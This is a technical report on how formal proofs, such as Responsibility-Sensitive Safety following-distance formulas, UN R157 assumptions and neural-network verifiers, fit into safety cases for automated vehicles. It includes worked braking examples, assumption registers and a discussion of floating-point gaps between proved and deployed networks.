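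However, the model may not drive like a careful human. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which a car cut in front of an American driver, then replaced the driver's braking with each of two models' responses. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had, and crashed in three events where they had not. The second, which brakes in proportion to the threat, generally braked much earlier than the drivers and may be overly careful.

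A planner that exactly matched the first model would satisfy the property and still crash where ordinary drivers did not. The sample is small and includes only attentive drivers who braked instead of steering. It also leaves out crashes, which could make human drivers look better than they are, but this probably has little effect because only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes.

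The choice of model also changes which crashes count against the car. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generated collisions in simulation and checked which of them a reference driver would have prevented. The first R157 model would have prevented 79.7% of them, the second 88.7%, and a driver following the RSS rules described below 97.1%. About a quarter of the collisions were preventable for some reference drivers but not for others.

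### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known property for road vehicles is that the car never causes a crash. It comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The approach is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper rules out a guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop other cars from hitting it.

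RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where visibility is limited. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must do so.

For the first rule, the minimum distance between a rear car and a front car travelling in the same direction is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} \,\right]_+$$

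where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at $a$ throughout its response time and then brakes at only $b_r$, while the front car brakes at $b_f$ from the start. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 6 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 15 metres at its original speed plus 0.4 metres from accelerating. It then needs another 82.7 metres to stop from 31.5 m/s. The front car stops in 56.3 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 15 + 0.4 + 82.7 − 56.3 = 41.8 metres, or about 1.4 seconds of travel at 30 m/s.

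While the gap is larger than this minimum, the rear car may drive as it likes, so a learned planner can control it. Once the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car must start braking at 6 m/s² or more within half a second, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves just enough room to avoid a collision even if the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The same reasoning applies each time the gap shrinks to the minimum, so the rear car never hits the front car, however long the drive. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes this as reducing future safety to a condition that the car can check now. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked version of the proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

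RSS defines a minimum sideways distance in a similar way. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, and the car must then correct whichever became too short last. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no cars collide on a road with parallel lanes if every car responds this way.

The result depends heavily on the numbers in the formula. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 11 metres sooner, and the rear car hits it at about 42 km/h. A developer could allow for any braking rate by assuming the car ahead can stop instantly, but the minimum distance would then be 98 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

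The formula can also fail when the rear car has better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that it compares where the two cars stop, and so misses collisions that happen while both are still braking. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and a loaded lorry ahead brakes at 5 m/s², with the other numbers unchanged. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the lorry's final position. But the rear car gains a metre on the lorry during its response time and another 2.7 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of at least 3.7 metres. The original proof is still correct, since it assumes that $b_r$ is smaller than $b_f$. A developer who adjusted $b_f$ to suit each vehicle ahead could break that assumption without noticing.

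Hasuo notes that each RSS rule covers one kind of scenario and needs its own proof, and that a complete set of rules would take enormous effort. A developer who writes "the planner complies with RSS" in a safety case should therefore list the scenarios that the proved rules cover.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

A car can keep every distance RSS requires and still break the law. Koopman and Widen mention an American recall of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. At an empty junction this endangers nobody, so a property about distances cannot rule it out.

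Temporal logic can, because it describes the order and timing of events. For example, the rule that a driver must restore a safe gap within three seconds after another car cuts in becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{cut-in} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\ \text{safe gap}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}$ means "at some moment in the next three seconds". *TR2MTL* (2024) explains that linear temporal logic, the simplest version, cannot express durations like this, but metric and signal temporal logic can. Researchers have written formulas by hand for motorways, junctions, overtaking and safe distances.

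In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) expressed traffic rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and checked them against recorded traffic. They call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined", so whoever writes the formula has to decide what the law leaves open. This is easy to get wrong. The formula above, for example, is true even if the gap is safe for an instant and then closes again, which is not safe driving.

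Exceptions cause more trouble, because a planner that provably never crosses a solid line will not cross one even to let an ambulance through. Rules can also conflict with each other. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formal models of several rules to find these conflicts before anyone builds a planner to obey them.

### Reachability and probability

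A reachability property holds when no path leads from the system's starting states to a forbidden state, such as a collision. In aviation the forbidden state is usually a near mid-air collision, so that the property fails before the aircraft touch.

In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues checked a property of this kind on a hand-written C++ motorway planner that Bosch and Cariad were developing. The tool they used extracts the planner's logic from the code, connects it to a model of a three-lane road, and searches every sequence of events possible in that model. Each second, each of the other cars can take any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s², and can start or abandon a lane change. If a sequence ends in a collision, engineers can replay it in a simulator. König and colleagues found two safety-relevant faults in intermediate versions of the planner.

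In the model, the planner has perfect perception, and the other cars never create a situation in which its car could not avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking immediately at up to 8 m/s². Without some such limit, the property would be false for every planner, because traffic can always box a car in and hit it. The model of other drivers in a reachability property therefore contains an implicit judgement about which collisions the car is supposed to prevent, a judgement that is explicit in RSS.

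A bound on probability is closer to what regulators mean by risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours, and suggest one per billion hours for machines. But a single rate doesn't show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. It could meet a bound on total deaths, but many people would still reject it. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) objects that there is no legal or social consensus on criteria based on distance or hours driven.

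Koopman and colleagues suggest a way to combine proof with probability. They divide the operational design domain into small regions, such as dry level road or an icy hill, each with its own limits, and prove a safe following distance separately for each one. The only probability left to estimate is the chance that the car has misjudged which region it is in. This makes a reviewer's work easier, because the proof and the estimate can be checked separately.

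### From the property to the claim

Whichever property P the developer chooses, the probability of harm has two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{not } P) + \Pr(\text{harm and } P)$$

Evidence for the proof's assumptions limits the first term. The second term is the probability that someone is hurt even though the property holds, and the proof provides no information about it.

The second term includes cases where robotaxis interfered with emergency services in San Francisco. According to Koopman and Widen, the services reported at least 55 such cases, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. Often the car had stopped because it could not safely handle the situation. A robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine keeps its RSS distance from everything ahead of it, but it increases the risk to the people waiting for the fire engine, which no collision property covers. The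 draft UN regulation treats this problem separately, in a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposed guidance for that paragraph.

A car can also stop where another vehicle will hit it, for instance in a motorway lane just beyond the crest of a hill. RSS makes the rear car responsible for keeping a safe gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring the front car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, but this could contradict its duty to brake for a car further ahead. Resolving such conflicts would mean considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof. They kept the simpler rule, and the property leaves out this danger partly because including it would have made the proof harder.

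Collision properties are also pass or fail, so they cannot rank trajectories that all avoid a collision (*Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, 2026). Passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare counts the same as leaving a metre and a half. RSS is better in this respect because engineers can measure how far the car stays above the minimum distance. But *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) criticises RSS for treating the driver's reaction as all or nothing. Careful drivers ease off early to avoid braking hard, but a car can satisfy RSS without doing this.

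### Does RSS only settle who is to blame?

In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly, or harder than people do, so human drivers keep running into it. Its total crash rate is twice that of human drivers, yet every crash is the other driver's fault. Passengers would not consider it safe. RSS allows such a car, because the front car may brake without a reason at any time, at any rate up to $b_f$.

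Mobileye's treatment of hidden pedestrians raises the same problem. In *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a child runs out between parked cars at 10 km/h, and the car's camera sees the child only when the car is 0.3 metres away. To be certain of stopping, the car would have to drive past parked cars at less than 1 m/s, which Mobileye rejects as too defensive. Instead, a car driving at a reasonable speed is not responsible for the collision if, once the child is visible, it brakes, does not accelerate, and has a lower average speed than the child until the impact. Mobileye argues that these conditions keep the impact speed low or make the pedestrian clearly at fault. That may be a reasonable compromise, but it is a rule about fault, and a car that follows it can still hit the child.

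Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied early to the charge that RSS exists to protect manufacturers from liability. He wrote that human judgement includes avoiding accidents, not merely avoiding blame. Under RSS, a car with a green light may not hit a vehicle that is blocking the junction. The fifth rule requires the car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, even by crossing a solid line, provided that it does not cause another. He added that critics would need to find an accident in which blame under RSS differs from common sense, and that Mobileye had found none among 37 crash types, which covered 99.4% of the crashes in a US government study.

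The fifth rule answers part of the objection well, because it gives the car duties towards drivers who have broken the rules. But it applies only once the situation is dangerous and the other driver has failed to respond, so it does nothing to discourage needless braking beforehand. Shashua's challenge also misses Koopman's point, because the drivers behind would be at fault under both common sense and RSS, and people would still be injured. Mobileye's analysis of the 37 types leaves out vehicle failures, loss of control and crashes into stationary objects. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticises RSS even as an account of blame, noting that it can assign responsibility wrongly when a car helps others by departing from the prescribed response.

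The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* defends the idea behind RSS by pointing out that people call a defensive driver safe even though someone else could still crash into them. That is a fair way to judge a driver, but the top claim of a safety case is about the risk to people, so it has to count an injured passenger regardless of who was at fault. Koopman would measure both all harm per mile and crashes where the car was to blame, since comparing them would show whether robotaxis reduce crashes or only shift the blame. An RSS theorem can support a claim about crashes where the car was to blame, but the developer needs data on every crash to support a claim about all harm.

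### Sorting the hazards

To find out how much a property covers, the developer starts with a list of hazards that was not derived from it. The 37 crash types, including those Mobileye left out, are a reasonable start. The developer then adds incidents from real operation. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that ran into the back half of an articulated bus because it was tracking the front half, and another that struck a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged the person while pulling over. The list should also include harms that show up only across a whole fleet, such as the transfer of risk onto vulnerable people, which Koopman and Widen identify in a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

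For each hazard, the developer tries to describe a case in which someone is hurt while the property and all its assumptions hold. If no such case is possible, the property covers the hazard. If one is easy to describe, the hazard needs other evidence. If only some forms of the hazard allow such a case, the developer splits the hazard until each part is clearly covered or clearly not. The table shows the result for a car with a proved RSS following distance and no other proof.

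| Hazard | Covered? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes within the assumed limit | Yes | Support for the assumptions |
| Car ahead brakes harder than the limit | No | Measurements of how hard vehicles brake, and estimates of injuries at the resulting impact speeds |
| Another car cuts in too closely to avoid by braking | No | Simulations based on real near-crashes |
| Car behind hits ours after needless braking | No | Rates of hard braking and of all rear-end crashes, whoever was at fault |
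| Child runs out from between parked cars | No | Speed limits near parked cars, track tests with dummies |
| Car blocks a fire engine | No | Trials with emergency services, reports from operation |
| Car moves off with a person trapped underneath | No | Analysis and tests of behaviour after a collision |
| Fleet shifts risk from passengers to pedestrians | No | Injury rates for each group of road users |

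Some of these hazards can become properties too. Koopman and Widen suggest requiring the car to pull out of the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the software estimates. Engineers could write that rule in temporal logic and try to prove that the planner obeys it, but they would also need evidence that the car recognises fire engines. If the developer can find neither a property nor other evidence to address a hazard, it has to narrow the operational design domain until the hazard no longer arises, or make a weaker top claim.

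## Listing the proof's assumptions and finding evidence for each

When a developer puts a proof into a safety case, each of the proof's assumptions becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. In the pedestrian example, Krook and colleagues use each component's formal model as its specification. One assumption in the proof is that actual acceleration exceeds the requested value by at most $\delta$. This becomes a requirement for the engineers building the brakes, who can test it without simulating pedestrians.

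The wording of an assumption determines what to test. The sensing assumption limits the position error in only one direction. The sensors must not place the pedestrian more than $\epsilon$ further away than they really are, but they may place the pedestrian closer, because that only makes the car brake earlier. An average error, in which errors in both directions cancel out, therefore can't support this assumption.

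Evidence for one assumption can also depend on another. Krook and colleagues would check the sensors on recorded drives, which works only if the pedestrians in the recordings stayed within the speeds the proof assumes for them. The allowed failure rate also depends on the type of road. On a 30 km/h street, they expect a pedestrian in the way once per 100 hours instead of once per 1,000, so the assumptions can be allowed to fail in at most one encounter in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

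Engineers usually discover the assumptions about sensors, brakes and pedestrians while building the model, because the proof fails without them. Other assumptions never appear in the formulas, so the developer has to add them to the list by hand. Examples are that the car's computer does the same arithmetic as the proof, that the program finishes in time, and that the proof tool has no bugs.

### What other road users may do

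The engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022 to settle which assumptions a safety model must make about other road users. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which slides on the draft by IEEE (2022) define as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

For each of several common driving situations, the standard lists the quantities for which the developer must assume a limit. If the car is following another vehicle, the developer must assume a maximum for how hard that vehicle can brake. If another vehicle is following the car, the developer must assume a maximum for that vehicle's acceleration and response time, and a minimum for its braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes walking speed and response time.

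IEEE 2846 gives the limits as symbols, without numbers. A developer can learn from it that a following-distance proof needs a maximum for the front vehicle's braking, but not whether to use 8 or 10 m/s². According to IEEE's working group, the standard also excludes perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Citing it in a safety case helps to show that the developer has not forgotten a type of behaviour in the listed situations. The values need separate support, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing, updating and validating them (IEEE (2024) describes its scope).

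Developers can take values from recorded traffic. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the standard's method to extract numerical limits from driving data. A longer recording will probably contain harder braking than a shorter one, so a developer should either state how often drivers exceed the chosen value or use a physical limit that they cannot exceed. The data should also come from the country where the vehicle will drive. Proposed UN guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers account for national differences when they apply the careful-driver standard.

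Pedestrian speeds show how much depends on the value chosen for an assumption. IEEE's slides collect published figures, including an average of 1.8 m/s for people crossing illegally at junctions, a maximum of 4.6 m/s in the same source, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s in another, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. If a pedestrian starts 3 metres from the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car covers 23 metres before the pedestrian reaches its path at 1.8 m/s, 9 metres at 4.6 m/s, and about 3 metres at 12.4 m/s. A large share of real jaywalkers would exceed the lowest figure, while assuming the highest would force the car to crawl past every occupied pavement.

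### The numbers in UN Regulation No. 157

R157, as published by UNECE, the UN commission responsible for it, requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h (1.4 m/s). The average jaywalker in IEEE's slides walks faster than that. The 5 km/h figure may be acceptable for a system meant for motorways, where pedestrians are rare, but a developer could not justify using it for a city robotaxi by citing R157.

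For a slower car that cuts in, R157 requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in m/s. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² only just removes the speed difference, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay. With a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule also assumes that the other car keeps a constant speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A proof of this requirement can use the same assumptions, but the developer still needs evidence about drivers who brake after cutting in.

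If the sensors detect no vehicle behind the car before a lane change, R157 requires the system to assume that one is approaching just beyond their range, at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. This is a good pattern for a proof because the system makes a cautious assumption when information is missing, instead of treating the road as empty.

The regulation's two reference drivers contain further assumptions.

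| Quantity | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Own braking | 7.6 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s² for comfort, 6 m/s² at most |
| Time for braking to build up | 0.6 s to reach 7.6 m/s² | The same rate of increase |
| Braking of the vehicle ahead | Avoids a crash at up to 9.8 m/s² with a two-second gap | 7 m/s² at most |
| Road friction | 1.0 | 1.0 |

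These values are not evidence that a particular automated car responds within 0.75 seconds, or that other cars never brake harder than 7 m/s². Olleja and colleagues point out that R157 gives no source for the values in the first model, although the Japanese manufacturers' association has published some background on them.

Copying the models' assumptions into a proof can leave the developer short of what R157 requires. The main text says that the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that "decelerates up to its full braking performance", provided that the vehicle has not just cut in too closely. Full braking can be about 10 m/s² on a dry road. The second model assumes 7 m/s², and at 30 m/s its formula classes a gap below 33.2 metres as unsafe. With 10 m/s², that threshold rises to 52.5 metres. A proof based on 7 m/s² would be correct but would not cover the hardest stops that the regulation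 includes.

German rules also offer some support for a higher figure. IEEE's slides quote a German rule that lets developers assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The German ordinance on autonomous vehicles, in the version Verkehrslexikon reproduces, ties the following distance to the ordinary traffic code, which generally requires drivers to be able to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Neither the quoted figure nor the code covers every case, such as when the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

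### Brakes, tyres and the road surface

The RSS example in the previous section gave a minimum following distance of 41.8 metres at 30 m/s. The table shows how that distance changes with the assumptions.

| Rear braking (m/s²) | Front braking (m/s²) | Response time (s) | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 41.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.6 | 46.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.5 | 53.1 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 55.0 |
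| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 83.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 94.4 |

The rear car's braking matters most. If it can brake at only 4 m/s², as it might on a wet road, the required distance rises from 41.8 to 83.2 metres. If the rear car still keeps only 41.8 metres and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car will hit it at about 65 km/h.

A wet road usually affects both cars. If rain cuts the braking of each by a third, the required distance is only 55.0 metres. A developer who wants to use that smaller figure also needs evidence that the car ahead never has much more grip than the car behind. Worn tyres on the rear car would make that claim false.

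On a level road, friction limits a car's deceleration to the friction coefficient times 9.8 m/s², so braking at 6 m/s² needs a coefficient of at least 0.61. The models in R157 use a coefficient of 1.0, which describes a very good dry surface. A 5% downhill slope reduces the maximum deceleration by roughly 0.5 m/s². The evidence for a braking assumption should therefore include track tests on the worst surface in the operational design domain, with worn tyres, hot brakes and a full load.

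A 2022 amendment to R157, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), applies the UN brake regulation's minimum braking performance of 5 m/s² to buses and heavy goods vehicles. A lorry developer can cite a passed brake test as evidence that the lorry can brake at 5 m/s² in conditions similar to the test's, but not on snow.

The car may also be able to brake harder than it should. The German ordinance generally limits acceleration to 2.4 m/s² in normal operation for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, although danger to people may justify exceeding it. From 36 km/h, a shuttle needs 8.3 metres to stop at 6 m/s² and 20.8 metres at 2.4 m/s². A proof that relies on the shorter distance every time someone steps into the road assumes hard braking, which protects the pedestrian but may make passengers fall, so the safety case has to account for their injuries too.

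### Inside the operational design domain and on the way out

A proof can cover less than the declared ODD. For example, it may assume dry-road braking when the ODD includes rain. Engineers can find such gaps by comparing the proof's assumptions with the ODD's conditions line by line, including combinations such as rain on a downhill slope.

Conditions that change during a drive are harder to deal with. Suppose the car is following at 41.8 metres on a dry road when both cars enter a shower and lose a third of their braking. The required gap rises to 55.0 metres. The car can make its present gap sufficient by slowing by about 6 km/h, which takes only a second or two, but it first has to detect that the road is slippery. Until it has done both, the proof does not apply.

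One solution is to use the wet-road figure whenever rain is possible. The car then has to drive somewhat slower or leave more space, but no new proof is needed. Another is to prove that the car can adjust in time if grip falls by a stated amount, whatever state it was in on the dry road. This proof adds an assumption about how quickly the car detects the loss of grip. Engineers can measure that detection time on a track by driving from dry asphalt onto a wetted surface.

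Regulators accept the ODD as a declared limit, together with a demonstration of what the car does when it reaches that limit. R157 requires the manufacturer to state the limits and list the types of situation in which the system asks the driver to take over. It also requires the car to adapt its speed to the weather. The German ordinance goes further by requiring the car to choose its path and speed so that it still meets the rules on collisions and distances when conditions change, even if that means stopping. Neither text gives the developer a friction value to use.

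The car can check some assumptions itself. In one example from R157, the system confirms that it has detected an object at or beyond its declared detection range at least once after starting. This would reveal a badly dirty or misaligned sensor, but other evidence is needed to show that learned perception detects every pedestrian at that distance.

### The difference between the proved network and the running one

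A proof about a neural network usually treats its weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but the car's computer rounds the result of nearly every calculation. The network's output can therefore depend on the order and precision of the calculations. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, worked out from left to right, gives 0 in single precision because that format cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1. Chips that do many additions in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

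Such differences have invalidated guarantees about verified networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested two image classifiers with MIPVerify, a tool meant to prove that no small change to a picture alters the network's answer. They looked for pictures that MIPVerify had declared safe but that the running network would classify differently after a permitted change. They tried 32 pictures per classifier on each of five common implementations of the network's calculations, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases on the implementation with the largest rounding errors, which is designed for speed.

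These networks were not planners, and Jia and Rinard deliberately chose pictures at the edge of what the tool would approve. In the hardest case where they succeeded, the network's score was about 0.0003 away from a wrong answer. If a planner's proved braking command clears its limit by a wide margin, ordinary rounding is unlikely to matter. But Jia and Rinard warn that a margin alone doesn't guarantee this, because some networks magnify rounding errors, so the developer needs a calculated bound on the error for the network in question.

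In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested eight verifiers on networks they had altered to behave differently on different computers. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another, and none of the verifiers reliably detected the problem. With another network, changing the number of images a graphics chip processed at once was enough to switch the behaviour.

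Nobody would produce such a network by accident, but a car maker that buys a planner from a supplier and checks it only with a verifier could miss deliberate sabotage. The result also means a proof should state which chip, precision and software library it applies to. Szász and colleagues note that one common verification method does cover the running network if the hardware always adds in the same order and the verifier copies that order and the rounding exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid, so that the computer can round away any error. Research continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

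The network in the car may also differ from the proved one because engineers often compress the weights and merge layers before installing it. They should run the proof on the converted network, or prove a limit on how far its outputs can differ from the original's. A checksum of the installed file then lets an assessor confirm that the car contains the right version. Similarly, a compiler can change the behaviour of hand-written code such as a monitor. The developer can use a compiler with a correctness proof, or analyse the compiled program.

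Timing is easier to overlook because the formula contains only one number for it. In the RSS example, 0.5 seconds has to cover everything from the camera image to the brakes taking hold, and every extra tenth of a second adds about 4.7 metres to the minimum distance. Processors slow down when they overheat, and some software takes longer with more objects around the car, so an average latency measured on a quiet road is poor evidence. Better evidence combines a worst-case analysis of running time, measurements under full load, and a separate timer that makes the car brake if the planner misses its deadline.

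Aviation has clear rules for checking these assumptions. DO-178C requires source code reviewers to check floating-point arithmetic and worst-case running time, and DO-333 covers compilation. ISO 26262 calls for an upper estimate of running time but does not explain how to relate a proof about real numbers to a network running on a graphics chip. R157 requires the manufacturer to identify the design methods and tools used for the software, which gives an assessor a reason to ask how the proof relates to the running network.

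### The proof tool and the model it works on

A verifier can also be wrong about the idealised network, before anyone installs it on a chip. Szász and colleagues repeated a 2021 test that exploits rounding errors in the verifier's calculations. Three of the eight verifiers failed it, and a fourth stopped with an error. In the pedestrian safety case, the machine-checked proof is the only evidence that the design is safe, so a tool error would remove all support for that claim. Krook and colleagues do not address the tool's correctness in their example and refer readers to a general argument that Habli and Kelly published in 2009.

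Standards deal with this through tool qualification, which means collecting evidence that a tool is reliable enough for its use. Under ISO 26262, the developer assesses whether a fault in the tool could introduce or miss a safety-relevant error, and how likely other checks are to catch it. If the assessment leaves too much doubt, the developer has to qualify the tool. For the most critical software, the preferred methods are validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard. In aviation, DO-330 sets out the process. For critical software, a verification tool needs stricter qualification if the developer uses its result to drop checks other than the one it automates. Developers often want a proof so that they can drop those other checks.

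Neural-network verifiers are hard to qualify because they are large research programs that change often and may rely on commercial solvers. A practical alternative is for the verifier to output a complete proof that a much smaller program can check, so that the developer needs to qualify only the checker. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used for the machine-checked RSS proof, has a similar design, in which every proof step must pass through a small trusted core.

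A bad design can pass even a perfect tool's checks if the model is wrong. Selvaraj (2022), in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, warns of subtle modelling errors that have this effect. As a simple illustration, if a model leaves out braking by the car ahead, a planner that never brakes can pass the proof. Contradictory assumptions are worse. If a model assumes both that the road is level and that it slopes, no situation satisfies both assumptions, so every statement about the car is trivially true.

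Engineers can test for these errors by using the tool to find a run in which all the assumptions hold and the planner has to brake hard to avoid a crash. They can also give it a planner with a known fault and check that the proof fails. Selvaraj has developed a way to extract a formal model from driving software automatically, which reduces the risk that the model describes a different planner from the one in the car.

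### An assumption register

A register keeps these claims in one place. The example below, for the following-distance proof, has one row for each type of assumption. A real register would be much longer and would also list the person responsible for each row and the hardware and software versions the evidence covers.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Evidence | Where rules or standards address it | If the evidence falls short |
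|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road users: the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Better tyres, or a crash that stops it abruptly | Measured braking in the countries of use, including emergency stops | R157 requires the car to cope with full braking | Assume 10 m/s² and keep 53.1 m |
| Vehicle: the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² or more | Wet road, worn tyres, heavy load, slope | Track tests for each surface and load | R157 applies a 5 m/s² minimum to heavy vehicles | Assume 4 m/s² and keep 83.2 m, or drive more slowly |
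| ODD: the car adjusts before its grip falls below the assumed level | Sudden shower, or ice in the shade | Track tests of how quickly the car detects lost grip | R157 requires declared limits and speed adapted to weather | Use the wet-road figure whenever rain is possible, and exclude icy conditions |
| Computer: braking starts within 0.5 s | Overloaded or overheated processor | Worst-case timing analysis and latency tests under full load | DO-178C and ISO 26262 both address running time | Use the longer time and add about 4.7 m per 0.1 s |
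| Tool: the proof is correct and its model allows hard braking ahead | Software bug or contradictory assumptions | Independent proof checker, trial with a faulty planner | ISO 26262 and DO-330 cover tool qualification | Restore the tests that the proof replaced |

The last column matters most when a reviewer rejects some of the evidence, because it shows whether the developer can repair the argument by changing a number or has to do more testing. The assumptions can also fail together. A sudden shower can make the second and third false at once, so the developer must not multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. Adding them, as in the pedestrian budget, is still valid.

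## Verifying a learned planner before deployment

The proof in the pedestrian example assumes that the planner requests full braking whenever the situation is not safe. If the planner is a neural network, engineers can try to prove that it does by calculating bounds on its output. The longest public test of such proofs comes from aircraft collision avoidance. In 2017 researchers proved several properties of 45 networks that advise drones which way to turn. Five years later, other researchers showed that a drone following those networks' advice perfectly could still nearly collide with another aircraft.

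### Bounding a network's output

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it. In the networks that engineers try to verify, this function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

As a toy example, suppose a network receives a car's sideways offset from the centre of its lane, $x$, which lies between −1 and 1 metre. It outputs the size of the steering correction in degrees:

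$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The developer wants to prove that the correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees.

One way to check the property is to split the problem into cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once these states are fixed, the whole network is a linear function, whose maximum is easy to calculate. In the example, $y = x$ when the offset is positive and $y = -x$ when it is negative. The correction is at most 1 degree in both cases, so the property holds. But a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ cases, which is about $10^{90}$ for 300 units.

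Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to skip most of the cases. Their program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. If it can rule out every input, the property holds. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear constraints. At first it ignores the rule linking each ReLU's input to its output, then it repairs violations one at a time, splitting a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each value, which leaves many ReLUs with only one possible state. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. But Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast for every network.

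Interval arithmetic is much faster but cruder. It passes a range through the network instead of a single number. In the example, each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the limit of 1.5 degrees because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive.

A linear relaxation keeps that connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If a ReLU's input lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

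$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the two ReLUs in the example are at most $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. The $x$ cancels in their sum, so the total is at most 1 degree, which proves the property without any case splits. The bound is still loose in places. For example, it allows a correction of 1 degree when the car is exactly in the centre, where the network outputs zero. A tool can tighten the bound by cutting the region into smaller pieces. For offsets of up to 10 centimetres, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.1 degrees.

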